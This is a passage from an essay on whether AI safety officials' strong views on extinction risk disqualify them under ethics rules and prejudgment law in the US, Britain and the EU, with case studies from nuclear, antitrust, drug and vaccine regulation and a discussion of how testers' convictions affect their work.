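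The policy's formal definition of a conflict is broader than its sentence about material gain, covering any "professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair someone's objectivity. A scientist who has built a career on a prediction arguably has a professional interest in being right, and the head of a government AI safety team may get a larger budget if ministers are frightened. But if such interests counted as conflicts, hardly any climate scientist could write for the IPCC, so the sentence about material gain is probably the better guide to what the panel meant.

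The American body was part of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) allows people with strong views to join a committee "as long as the individual remains open to new learning" that could change those views. The Academies may then add members who disagree, but they will not appoint someone whose mind nothing could change. Earlier guidance stated more bluntly that the Academies expect committee members to have points of view.

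The Academies treat financial interests much more strictly. A person generally cannot serve on a committee if its work could directly and predictably affect their finances or their spouse's, or if they currently work for a company with such an interest. The Academies make exceptions only when they can find nobody else with the necessary expertise, and they have to publish the conflict.

The disclosure rules cover beliefs. Members must declare any public statement from the past five years that takes a position on an issue central to the committee's work, and any job or advisory role in that period at an organisation that has taken such a position. They would have to declare an essay that gives a 50% chance of extinction, or a newspaper column that calls the idea nonsense.

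A strong view may even be a reason to appoint someone. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of academies, recognises in its policy that a panel may need a particular view to balance another that is strongly held. This works only if the people choosing the panel actually balance it. In 1997 Congress required the National Academies to avoid direct conflicts of interest on their federally funded panels and to seek a balance of viewpoints. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, later reported serious breaches of both rules.

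All of these policies are for groups that write reports. A committee can balance alarmed members with sceptics, but an official who alone decides whether to fine a company has no colleagues to provide that balance. The IPCC's approach therefore suits the chair of a scientific report much better than it suits a regulator, to whom the law applies other tests.

### American ethics law

The main American statute on conflicts of interest covers financial interests and does not cover opinions, however extreme. The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), or 18 USC 208, makes it a crime for a federal official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, or an organisation with which the official is negotiating a job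 also count. Taking part includes giving advice and carrying out investigations, so the statute applies to officials who run tests as well as those who impose fines.

The statute clearly covers an official who is discussing a job with the developer under review, because the developer has money at stake. It may not cover one who is discussing a job with a safety nonprofit, because a ruling on one company's model will not usually change the nonprofit's income, even if the nonprofit cares far more about the result.

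A broader rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers cases in which a reasonable person who knew the facts would question an official's impartiality. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) sets out this rule, which mainly concerns matters involving specific parties with whom the official has certain ties, including relatives, anyone the official worked for in the past year, and any organisation in which the official is an active participant. Paying dues to a campaign for an AI pause would not make someone an active participant, but acting as its spokesperson would. Even then, the campaign would normally have to be a party to the case, or represent one, for the rule to apply automatically.

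General policy is mostly outside this rule. In one of its examples, a Labor Department employee is helping to draft safety legislation that will cost her husband's employer money, and she may carry on because the legislation does not involve specific parties. (The criminal statute is wider here. An official who owns shares in a developer may have to stay out of a rule aimed at a small group of AI companies, even though it names none of them.)

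Officials who worry about some other circumstance, such as a lifelong friendship with a company's manager, should use the same procedure to decide whether to withdraw. A note at the end of the rule makes it difficult to argue that a belief is such a circumstance. Under the note, nothing in the rule suggests that employees should stay out of a matter "because of their political, religious, or moral views".

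A p(doom) may not be any of those. A call for a pause is a political view, and the belief that extinction would be worse than any delay is a moral one, but the 50% itself is a forecast. Read literally, the note would protect an official who opposes AI on religious grounds but not one who had worked through the evidence. An ethics officer would probably avoid such a strange result, but the wording is open to argument.

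CustomsMobile's *Overview* (2026), a reprint of the regulations, includes a note that also allows supervisors to withhold work from someone over impartiality concerns the rule does not cover. A supervisor could quietly give the file to a colleague without finding that anyone had done anything wrong. The note does not bar supervisors from doing this only to pessimists about AI risk, or only to optimists.

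### Prejudgment in American courts

In the leading American case on prejudgment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a charm school, Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, of misleading advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students as airline stewardesses. An examiner held hearings and ruled that the FTC should dismiss all the charges, but FTC lawyers appealed to the agency's five commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech urging newspapers to turn away dubious advertisements. He did not name Cinderella, but his examples included ads about "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". Seven months later the commissioners, including Dixon, found against the school on six of the thirteen charges.

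In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the commission's order. Under the court's test, an official may not judge a case if a disinterested observer may conclude that the official has already "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law." The judges thought that a public statement could entrench an official in a position and make it hard to change after reading the evidence. The commission would have had a majority without Dixon's vote, but the judges still sent the case back to be decided without him, because nobody can measure how much one member influences the others. They accepted, however, that an agency may announce that it has "reason to believe" a company broke the law.

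An official who criticises a whole industry is in a much safer legal position. In *All-State Industries*, the company objected that the FTC's chairman had written to a Senate committee condemning practices like its own. The court called the argument superficial, because speaking out about such practices was part of the FTC's job.

The restrictions on officials are even looser when an agency is writing general rules. In November 1977 Michael Pertschuk, one of Dixon's successors as FTC chairman, argued in a speech that advertisers exploit children's inexperience and that sugary foods may harm children. The following April the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Advertisers sued to have Pertschuk removed from the rulemaking, and the trial judge agreed, relying on *Cinderella*.

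The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The court held that an official must leave a rulemaking only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Pertschuk had discussed a legal theory and the facts it assumed, but he remained free to change his mind. He had also spoken before the FTC proposed the rule and had told his audience that the agency must be "rigorous and open-minded", which helped his case.

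The court's reasoning depends on the distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts. Adjudicative facts concern particular parties, such as who did what, when, and with what motive. Legislative facts are general facts that help an agency decide its policy, and the judges noted that they are crucial to predicting future events and evaluating risks. The probability that AI kills everyone is a clear example of a legislative fact. Judge Leventhal added in a concurrence that it would be absurd for an agency to start making a rule unless it had first become concerned about a problem.

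The same judgment describes *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), an older Supreme Court case that helps officials who do have to judge a company. FTC commissioners had told Congress and the president that a certain pricing practice amounted to illegal price-fixing, and then had to decide whether cement companies had broken the law by using it. The Supreme Court let the commissioners decide the case because their earlier statements did not necessarily mean that their minds were "irrevocably closed".

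### Bias and closed minds in Britain

British courts test for bias by asking whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see a real possibility of it. The test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually cited as *Porter v Magill*. Cooper (2007) calls it the key test for any bias challenge in *When not to sit*, an article for tribunal members.

An auditor investigated Westminster City Council's sale of houses at a discount, which cost the city £31 million, and concluded that the council's leader, Shirley Porter, was guilty of wilful misconduct. According to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, Porter argued that the auditor appeared biased because he had given a press conference during the investigation. At the press conference he had referred to his provisional findings. Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case* reports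 that Lord Hope thought this was an "error of judgment" but not apparent bias. Dixon faced worse consequences for saying less, so the British observer may be slightly slower to infer bias than the American one.

New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) describes that observer as "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious" in its summary of *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. In that case, a Palestinian woman objected to a judge who belonged to a Jewish lawyers' association whose magazine had printed hostile articles about the Palestine Liberation Organisation. The Lords saw no apparent bias in membership alone. But Lord Hope wrote, in the copy of the judgment held by UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, that he would have found bias without difficulty if the judge had associated herself with those views "by word or deed". Open hostility to a group can therefore be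 enough to show apparent bias in someone acting as a judge, even if they have never mentioned the person whose case they are deciding.

Courts are more lenient with politicians and others who make policy. The law allows them a predisposition, which means leaning towards an answer, even strongly, but not predetermination, which means having already settled on it. In *Bovis Homes Ltd v New Forest District Council* (2002), Mr Justice Ouseley explained that an official who has predetermined a matter starts with the decision and works back to the reasons, so the reasons are "a sham" even if they include every relevant consideration.

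The Court of Appeal applied this distinction to a council planning committee in *Lewis* (2008). Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Lewis) v Persimmon Homes Teesside Ltd* reports that councillors did not have to set aside the views on planning policy they had formed when seeking election, and that appearances generally matter less for them than for judges. Commentators describe the test in slightly different ways that will usually give the same answer. According to New Law Journal's *Judicial Review* (2008), the court itself assesses whether minds were closed, or whether there was too great a risk that they were. Greaves, in *Abiding by the rules*, asks whether a fair-minded observer would see a real risk of closed minds.

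Parliament went further in the Localism Act 2011, which bars courts from finding that a councillor had a closed mind just because the councillor had previously indicated a view. But the Act protects members of local authorities, so it does not cover an AI official, who is a civil servant or works for a regulator.

### The duty of impartiality in the European Union

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It also entitles them to be heard before an institution takes a measure against them, and to receive reasons for its decision.

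The Court of Justice divides impartiality into two requirements. Nobody who handles the matter may show personal prejudice, and the institution must organise its procedure to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A company that relies on the second requirement does not have to prove that anyone was biased.

In *August Wolff* (2019) the court used it to annul a decision restricting a medicine. The scientist who led the EU's assessment worked for the German drugs regulator, which was in a legal dispute with the manufacturer over the same product. That was enough, even though the scientist only helped prepare an expert opinion for the European Commission and did not take the final decision. The problem, however, was the scientist's employer rather than any belief about medicines.

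### Three officials and three tasks

Suppose a government employs three officials with no financial interest in AI and no ties to a developer or campaign. Clara has said on television that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Martin has written in a newspaper that such fears are baseless. Ruth has told a conference that one developer, Company X, should be shut down. No court appears to have ruled on officials quite like them, so the answers below are predictions.

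| Official | Drafting a rule for all developers | Fining Company X | Advising a minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Martin | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Ruth | Probably allowed | Should withdraw | Allowed on general policy, risky on Company X |

None of them has a conflict of interest under the IPCC's policy, the National Academies' policy or the American criminal statute. The American impartiality rule does not cover them either, unless someone persuades an ethics officer that an opinion is one of the "other circumstances" that raise doubts about impartiality.

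The officials' views are least likely to disqualify them from working on the general rule. To remove Clara in the United States, a developer would need clear and convincing evidence that nothing could change her mind about the rule, and her 50% estimate suggests uncertainty. Martin's "baseless" sounds more final, but he could still be open to a rule about cyberattacks or fraud. In Britain, both would count as predisposed, which is allowed. Article 41 matters less here because it protects people whose own affairs an institution is handling. Ruth could probably work on the rule too, since her remark concerns one company rather than the rule's merits, but her involvement would be harder to defend if she proposed a threshold that happened to catch only Company X.

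To fine Company X, an official would have to decide a much narrower question, such as whether the company reported a serious incident by the legal deadline. Clara can believe that AI will probably be a disaster and still check when a report was sent. In the United States, *Cement Institute* supports her position. She is probably safe in Britain and the EU too, as long as her remarks were about the technology.

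If she had also said that all AI companies lie about their safety tests, and Company X was charged with lying about one, her general belief would have become a belief about the facts of the case. Lord Hope's remark in *Helow* would then be a serious problem for her. Martin would have the same problem if he had written that the companies are scrupulously honest.

Ruth should withdraw in all three places. Dixon lost a case over a speech that did not name the company, and Ruth went further by naming it and choosing the punishment. An official who had announced that Company X was a model citizen and deserved no penalty should withdraw for the same reason. Either official might have a stronger case for staying if the remark was old. If Ruth made hers five years ago, about different management and a different product, a fair-minded observer might not object to her taking part.

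Although the tests treat alarm and complacency alike, companies decide which cases reach a judge. A company that Clara fines has a strong reason to sue and the money to do it. If Martin lets the company off, it will not complain, and members of the public often cannot challenge a decision not to act. American courts, for instance, usually refuse to review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Judges will therefore hear much more about officials who worry too much than about those who worry too little, and a regulator that fears lawsuits could come to prefer Martin for reasons unrelated to his judgment.

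### Advice to a minister

Most of the law on prejudgment applies to decision-makers, so advisers are relatively free. In the United States, the criminal statute covers advice, but only where there is a financial interest. Britain's Civil Service Code requires civil servants to base their advice on the evidence, not to ignore inconvenient facts, and to serve governments of different parties equally well. Clara could tell a minister that she puts the risk at 50%, but she would also have to mention that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. That figure is equally inconvenient for Martin, and he would have to mention it too.

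A developer could not easily challenge the advice in a British court, because judges there review decisions rather than briefings. It would have to show that the advice had made the minister's decision unlawful, perhaps because Ruth had left out evidence in Company X's favour that the minister was obliged to consider. Under EU law, a company could cite *August Wolff* to argue that an adviser's apparent bias is enough to overturn a decision. That argument looks strong against Ruth if she prepared the file on Company X, but weak against Clara or Martin.

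### Where the law is unclear

The hardest case may be deciding whether a company can release a particular model. The decision concerns a named party, which suggests the strict *Cinderella* test. But it also depends on a prediction about future danger, and the D.C. Circuit gave such predictions as a reason for a looser test in rulemaking. Clara's general views about AI bear directly on that prediction, but hardly at all on whether a company missed a deadline. A court would probably begin with the strict test because a single company stands to lose. It would then have to decide whether holding a view about AI in general counts as having already judged the facts about this model. The older cases, which involved charm schools and cement, do not settle that question.

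British law has a similar gap. In *Lewis*, the court gave elected councillors latitude partly because voters choose them for their views, but Clara is unelected. Judges might apply the stricter *Porter v Magill* test to any official who imposes a penalty. But Clara may also owe her job to her expertise and the views that came with it, so there is still an argument for giving her some latitude.

It is also uncertain what counts as a closed mind. If Martin literally means that the probability of extinction is zero, under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it, whereas evidence could still move someone who starts at 1%. Clara might revise her estimate after every test result and still have a fixed decision, because she considers extinction so much worse than delay that no achievable result would lead her to approve a release. In rulemaking, a court might well treat her weighing of the harms as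 a policy judgment that officials are supposed to make. But a company waiting for approval of its model could fairly say that its hearing was pointless.

Officials in either position could protect themselves by saying in advance what would change their decision. If Clara can describe test results that would lead her to approve a model, and Martin can describe results that would lead him to block it, a court will find it difficult to conclude that either has an unalterably closed mind.

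## Officials in other fields whose views were challenged

People have objected to the views of American officials in several older fields, though nobody seems to have gone to court yet over an AI official's views on risk. Four of the challenged officials or groups worked on nuclear waste, antitrust, heart drugs and vaccines. Two kept their positions and two did not, and the law on prejudgment only partly explains the difference.

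### A geologist and a nuclear waste site

Geologist Allison Macfarlane spent years studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy planned to bury the country's most radioactive waste. She co-edited a book about the site in 2006. In 2012 she became chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether the department may build there. The NRC had stopped work on the department's application, but in August 2013 a federal court ordered it to continue. Ten days later Nye County, which contains the site and wanted the licensing to go ahead, asked Macfarlane to withdraw from the case.

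Her criticism was mostly about the department's main evidence of safety, a computer model that combined smaller models of the climate, the rock and the waste containers to predict how much radiation would escape. It predicted a dose of 0.1 millirems a year ten thousand years after burial. Macfarlane had written that nobody could validate a model of such a complex system over such a long time, and that regulators should rely on it less and compare the mountain with other sites.

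*Nye County's Motion for Recusal/Disqualification of NRC Commissioner Allison M. Macfarlane* (Andersen and Clare, 2013) pointed out that federal rules required the department to use this kind of model. The county's lawyers conceded that Macfarlane had been entitled to her opinion as an academic, but doubted that she could fairly judge an application based on a method she had rejected. They also cited a 2009 magazine article in which she had answered "yes" when asked whether the site was unsuitable.

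NRC commissioners rule on recusal requests themselves, so Macfarlane judged her own impartiality. She applied the standard for federal judges, which is whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would doubt it. Macfarlane (2013) replied in *Decision on the Motion of Nye County, Nevada, for Recusal/Disqualification* that she had never read the application and had done her research years before the department submitted it. Her book had expressly left readers to decide whether the site was suitable. She also argued that the public would lose out if a commissioner with expertise in geology stepped aside unnecessarily.

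The official had not read the application, which is a good answer to the charge that she had already judged it. It is a weaker answer to the county's point about the model, because she had argued that no model of this kind could be validated, and reading one more example was unlikely to change her mind. An AI official who has written that no test can rule out deception by a capable model would be in much the same position if the law required companies to submit such tests. That official could still apply the law, but a company might reasonably want an explanation of how they would evaluate its tests.

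No court decided whether she was right to stay. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the county's challenge because her refusal was "neither final, nor ripe for review", according to Dillon, a trade journalist. ExchangeMonitor's *Court Dismisses Motion for an Injunction of NRC Chair* (2014) reports that the challengers had feared she would use the delay to set the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) strategy on the site. But an NRC transcript shows that, while she was chair, the commission approved an order setting out how to resume the licensing. This is only modest evidence of her open-mindedness, since a court had told the NRC to do so. The staff finished their safety report, but the hearings were still suspended in 2018, long after she had left, and she never had to judge the application.

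Three of her colleagues on the NRC had been asked at a Senate confirmation hearing whether they would "second guess" the department's decision to abandon Yucca Mountain, and each said no. Two states then wanted them off the case, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *NRC commissioner recuses from Yucca case*. One of the three did step aside, but for another reason. Senators had in effect asked the nominees to prejudge a case, and the nominees had done so. A nominee to an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if a senator asked about a particular model.

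### An antitrust scholar and two technology companies

Lina Khan became known in 2017, as a law student, for an article arguing that American antitrust law had failed to deal with Amazon. She also worked for Open Markets, a group that campaigns against monopolies, and for a congressional committee that investigated large technology companies. She became chair of the FTC in June 2021, and within a month Amazon and Facebook had each petitioned for her to withdraw from matters concerning them.

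In August 2021 the FTC voted 3–2 to file a new version of its antitrust suit against Facebook. Khan voted with the majority, and Facebook argued that her participation made the suit improper. Judge James Boasberg rejected this argument in January 2022. He reasoned that Khan was acting as a prosecutor rather than a judge when she voted to sue, and that a prosecutor is allowed to think the defendant broke the law. He also saw no sign of a personal grudge or a financial interest in her criticism of Facebook.

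A neutral judge still heard the case against Facebook, by then called Meta. In November 2025, after a trial, Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta had a monopoly. Amazon's petition did not keep Khan off its case either, and she voted to sue the company in 2023.

The comparison with a prosecutor does not hold when the FTC hears a case itself. In 2022 it challenged Meta's purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software, both in federal court and in its own proceedings, where Khan might have had to help decide the outcome. Meta's *Petition for Recusal* asked her not to take part in any decision about the merger. Open Markets had urged the FTC in 2017 to block all further acquisitions by Facebook, which is close to having a view on the Within deal before it was proposed.

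On 31 August 2022 the FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, recommended that Khan withdraw from the Meta case. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023), Pankey was concerned about the appearance of bias but concluded that taking part would not violate ethics rules, and left the choice to Khan. The American Prospect, a magazine sympathetic to Khan, says that Pankey relied on a catch-all provision about things that look bad. So at least one ethics official has treated an official's past positions as grounds for withdrawing, despite the note in the federal rules that protects political views.

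Pankey's memo also acknowledged Boasberg's ruling. The memo, as quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023), said that none of the statements Facebook had cited required Khan to withdraw "from her service as prosecutor". That left open whether she could act as a judge. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, wrote in a dissent published by the FTC that this was precisely the question before the commissioners.

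Khan refused to withdraw, and the FTC denied Meta's petition in February 2023. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, reports that Wilson resigned partly because of the decision. Khan never had to rule on the merger, because a federal judge in California had declined to block it and the FTC dropped its challenge.

The public learned the full advice only in June 2023, when Bloomberg obtained the memo. Later that month the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises executive-branch officials, revealed that Pankey owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta stock. The FTC defended Pankey, and the advice may well have been sound. Still, Pankey owned shares in Meta while advising Khan to withdraw, whereas Khan had opinions about the company but no reported shares in it.

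### A cardiologist and a blood thinner

Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist in Los Angeles, was due to sit on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel that met on 3 February 2009 to consider prasugrel, a blood thinner developed by Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo. He had told Reuters that the bleeding risks were less clear-cut than Lilly claimed.

The day before the meeting, the FDA withdrew his invitation. Der Arzneimittelbrief, a German drug bulletin, reports that Lilly had intervened and that the other members learned of his removal only on the morning of the meeting. They voted 9–0 to recommend approval.

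The FDA first explained that it had not finished vetting Kaul. According to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, staff noticed on the Friday before the meeting that he had presented five short papers at a heart conference the previous year. They saw no financial conflict of interest but thought the papers might show "intellectual bias".

Later that month the agency changed its position and said it should not have barred Kaul, according to *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel* (Perrone, 2009). CBS News' *FDA Admits It Was Wrong to Ax Critic of Lilly's Effient* reports, citing a congressman who had taken up the case, that the agency later admitted the staff who removed him had no authority to do so. By March Kaul was on the list for the committee's next drug review, this time as a permanent member.

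One more vote would not have changed a 9–0 result, and the FDA approved prasugrel that July with a prominent warning about bleeding. But the panel had lost a member who had studied the drug's weak points, and one participant said the meeting had the atmosphere of a family picnic. The panel also had a possible cancer risk to discuss. Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient)* noted that 33 patients taking prasugrel had died of cancer, compared with 21 taking an older drug. That difference could have been due to chance, but an FDA medical team leader's analysis found about 40% more new solid cancers among patients on prasugrel, a result less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

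Kaul's case is the hardest to fit into the legal categories. His doubts were about the product under review, so a court might have called them prejudgment if he had been a judge. But he had formed them by analysing data, a skill the FDA wanted in its advisers. Excluding everyone who has already studied a drug would leave a panel seeing the evidence for the first time.

The FDA later changed how it screened advisers for intellectual conflicts. It also tried a milder remedy with Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, who had protested at Kaul's removal. When Wolfe was due to take part in a review of contraceptives, the agency offered him a seat in the discussion but no vote, according to the Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Advisory Committee Highlights FDA’s Continued Credibility Gap*. A safety institute could similarly let a tester who has publicly criticised a developer's model present an analysis while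 somebody else signs off the result.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. The committee is more powerful than most advisory bodies because health insurers have to cover the vaccines it recommends. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee.

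Kennedy gave his reasons in a newspaper article that his department, HHS, republished. He cited a 2000 House investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. These problems were real but at least 16 years old, and an incomplete form does not prove a conflict. Kennedy added that most of the current members had received substantial funding from drug companies, but he named none of them. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that his statement gave no details of any current member's conflicts.

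He also wrote, incorrectly, that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine. It withdrew its recommendation for Rotashield in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against using a nasal-spray flu vaccine in the coming season.

Kennedy also wrote that most members probably meant well but that "industry-aligned incentives and paradigms" enforced a narrow orthodoxy. A paradigm is a way of thinking, so he was objecting partly to what the members believed, as well as to money. In its official announcement, HHS (2025) gave a third, political reason. Without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

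Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. Appointments had historically taken about two years and involved letters of recommendation and a detailed review, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The new committee voted to stop recommending flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal and to make COVID vaccination an individual decision. It also voted, 8 to 3, to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decision when the mother tests negative for the virus.

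The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge found that they were likely to win (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Federal law requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the work they have to do. Of the 15 members at the time, only six appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading.

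The plaintiffs had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, but Murphy's finding about balance rested mainly on expertise and the hurried appointments. By that reasoning, whether someone could serve on the committee would depend on their experience, not their views on vaccines.

Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and suspended the votes, along with a separate CDC decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations. The government appealed only over the appointees. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges questioned the legal basis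 for blocking the appointees. The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Even if Kennedy was right that the old committee approved vaccines too readily, replacing it all at once had left the country without a working committee for months.

### Who stayed and who lost a seat

| Case | What people objected to | Role | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
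| Macfarlane | Criticism of a site and its safety model | Judge of an application | Macfarlane herself | Stayed |
| Khan | Criticism of large technology companies | Prosecutor and possible judge | A court on the lawsuit, Khan and the FTC on the merger | Stayed |
| Kaul | Doubts about one drug | Adviser | FDA staff | Removed, then reinstated |
| Vaccine committee | Alleged industry ties and a "pro-industry orthodoxy" | Advisers | The health secretary | All removed |

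Macfarlane and Khan decided cases, where the law on prejudgment is strictest, yet they kept their positions while the advisers lost theirs. This is probably because Macfarlane and Khan had fixed terms and could rule on their own recusal, at least at first, whereas an agency can drop an adviser at short notice. Four controversial cases can't establish a general rule, but most AI safety officials in Britain and the United States advise and test, so their jobs are more like Kaul's than Khan's.

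Statements about specific cases gave objectors stronger grounds than general views did. Macfarlane could defend a book about modelling more easily than a "yes" about the site, and Khan's record on Facebook's acquisitions caused her more trouble than her general theory of antitrust. Yet Kennedy removed the vaccine advisers without quoting anything they had said. Avoiding remarks about specific cases will help an official before a judge, but it offers little protection against a minister who wants different advisers.

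Withdrawal also had, or would have had, very different effects on the bodies. The FTC voted 3–2 both to refile the Facebook suit and to challenge the Within merger in court, so without Khan the votes would have tied and it could not have sued. The NRC would have lost its expert on the geology of waste disposal. The FDA's panel lost a sceptic and voted unanimously, and the vaccine committee lost every member with experience of its recent work. None of the objectors proposed a replacement with similar expertise and different opinions, which would have addressed the alleged bias with less harm to the body.

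Everyone who objected stood to gain. Nye County wanted the licensing to proceed, Meta and Amazon wanted less scrutiny from the FTC, Lilly wanted its drug approved, and Kennedy wanted a majority. Nevada, which opposed the waste site, argued that Macfarlane should stay. An interested party can still be right, and often no one else follows the matter closely enough to object.

Macfarlane, Khan and Kaul had each criticized a project, a company or a product. The vaccine advisers were accused of the opposite, approving everything. Both complaints could arise over AI. A developer might want to exclude a tester who fears extinction, and a worried minister might want to dismiss a panel that has never found a model too dangerous to release.

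### How AI differs

Macfarlane could separate her opinion of the mountain from her job because the law required her to decide a different question, whether the application met the NRC's regulations. The FTC had to prove its case under antitrust law, and the FDA's panel advised an agency with long-established standards for approving drugs. AI officials often have no such standard. Britain's institute has no statutory test for whether a model is safe enough, so a tester who gives an opinion on that must rely partly on personal judgment. The EU's AI Act does set obligations, so an official there could use Macfarlane's defence more easily.

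The evidence in these fields was also older and better. Kaul and Lilly were arguing about a completed trial with more than 13,000 patients, and doctors have decades of data on most childhood vaccines. If Kaul's doubts were mistaken, his colleagues could have used the trial data to show him. Nobody has comparable data on whether a more capable AI system would escape human control. Yucca Mountain is the closest parallel, because the department was predicting events thousands of years ahead and nobody could wait to check the predictions. Even there, geologists could drill into rock that would be much the same a year later, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months of a test.

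That speed also weakens the defence of not having read the file. Macfarlane's research was years old by the time the application reached her, but someone who tests a developer's new model may have tested the previous one in the spring and formed a low opinion of the company's safeguards. This knowledge is useful, and a testing body that rotated its staff to avoid it would keep losing the people who know where to look for problems.

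Murphy could count the vaccine experts because the committee's charter lists the expertise its members must have. There is no settled list for AI. A minister could fill a panel with machine-learning engineers who have barely read any safety research, or with safety researchers who have never trained a large model, and call either one a panel of experts. A government that wants courts or anyone else to be able to check its appointments would have to write down the required expertise before choosing the members.

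## Whether strong views make a better or worse official

Ethics rules and court rulings determine who may take part in a decision about an AI company, but not who would do the work best. Fear of AI or confidence that it is safe might make an official more thorough or less reliable. Economists and political scientists have modelled how officials' convictions affect their work, and researchers have tried to measure the effect in other fields. Nobody seems to have measured it among people who test AI for governments, so the evidence about them is indirect.

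### Why worried people might do the job well

Looking for a flaw in an AI model is tedious, and most attempts find nothing. A tester who thinks the model is probably fine can reasonably stop after a week of clean results, while one who expects a serious flaw will try another approach. Their reports may look much the same, because a reader can't tell much from "we found nothing" about how hard the tester looked.

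Field's survey suggested that people who fear a hazard tend to study it, so a government that hired only unworried people would probably get fewer who had read the literature. Developers also pay AI researchers far more than governments do, so someone who gives up that money to test models for a ministry probably thinks the work is very important. The usual reason is presumably a belief that AI could do great harm, though an optimist who wants testing to win the public's trust in AI might also accept the lower pay.

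People worried about a risk may also look for problems where others don't. Kaul knew the weak points in the evidence for prasugrel because he had looked for them.

This is an argument for hiring people who are worried enough to investigate but not certain of what they will find. A tester who is sure that any capable model will fool the test has as little reason to run it as one who is sure the model is harmless.

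### Why their agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a field has 1,000 machine-learning researchers, 100 of whom are very worried about AI. A government testing body advertises for staff, and 40 of the worried researchers apply, along with 10 of the other 900. The very worried make up 80% of the applicants, compared with 10% of the field. If the body hires from the applicants at random, a journalist could truthfully report that about 80% of the government's experts fear a catastrophe. That figure would be much the same whether or not the fear was justified, so it is little evidence that the fear is justified.

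Developers' staff are a selected group too. People who expect AI to kill everyone mostly avoid building it, so calm among a company's engineers is equally weak evidence that nothing is wrong. (Some worried people do join developers, hoping to make the work safer, which muddies the picture.)

Selection makes a headcount of worried people less informative, but it has no bearing on their reasons or test results. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter how worried the tester was beforehand. Changes of mind are also more informative than settled views. Ten engineers who became worried after two years at a testing body would be better evidence than fifty who were worried when they joined, although it would still matter whether the test results or anxious colleagues had changed their minds.

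A body that recruits from one camp may also have blind spots. If five testers each have an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that none of them would think to look for that kind of flaw, the chance that all five miss it is at least 10%, and hiring five more people like them barely helps. Testers preoccupied with deception might overlook a routine fault in how a model handles hospital records, and optimists who tested only for routine faults would miss deception.

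People also tend to check a result more carefully when it surprises them. If a team worried about AI risk sees what looks like deception in a model, it may publish without noticing a bug in its test. The same team would have checked the code line by line if the test had found no deception. An unworried team is likely to do the reverse.

### An adviser who wants to change the minister's mind

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, examined whether a decision-maker should want an adviser who disagrees with her, even if he is no cleverer than one who agrees. In their model, the two want the same thing and differ only in their prior beliefs, and each knows the other's. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't fake it.

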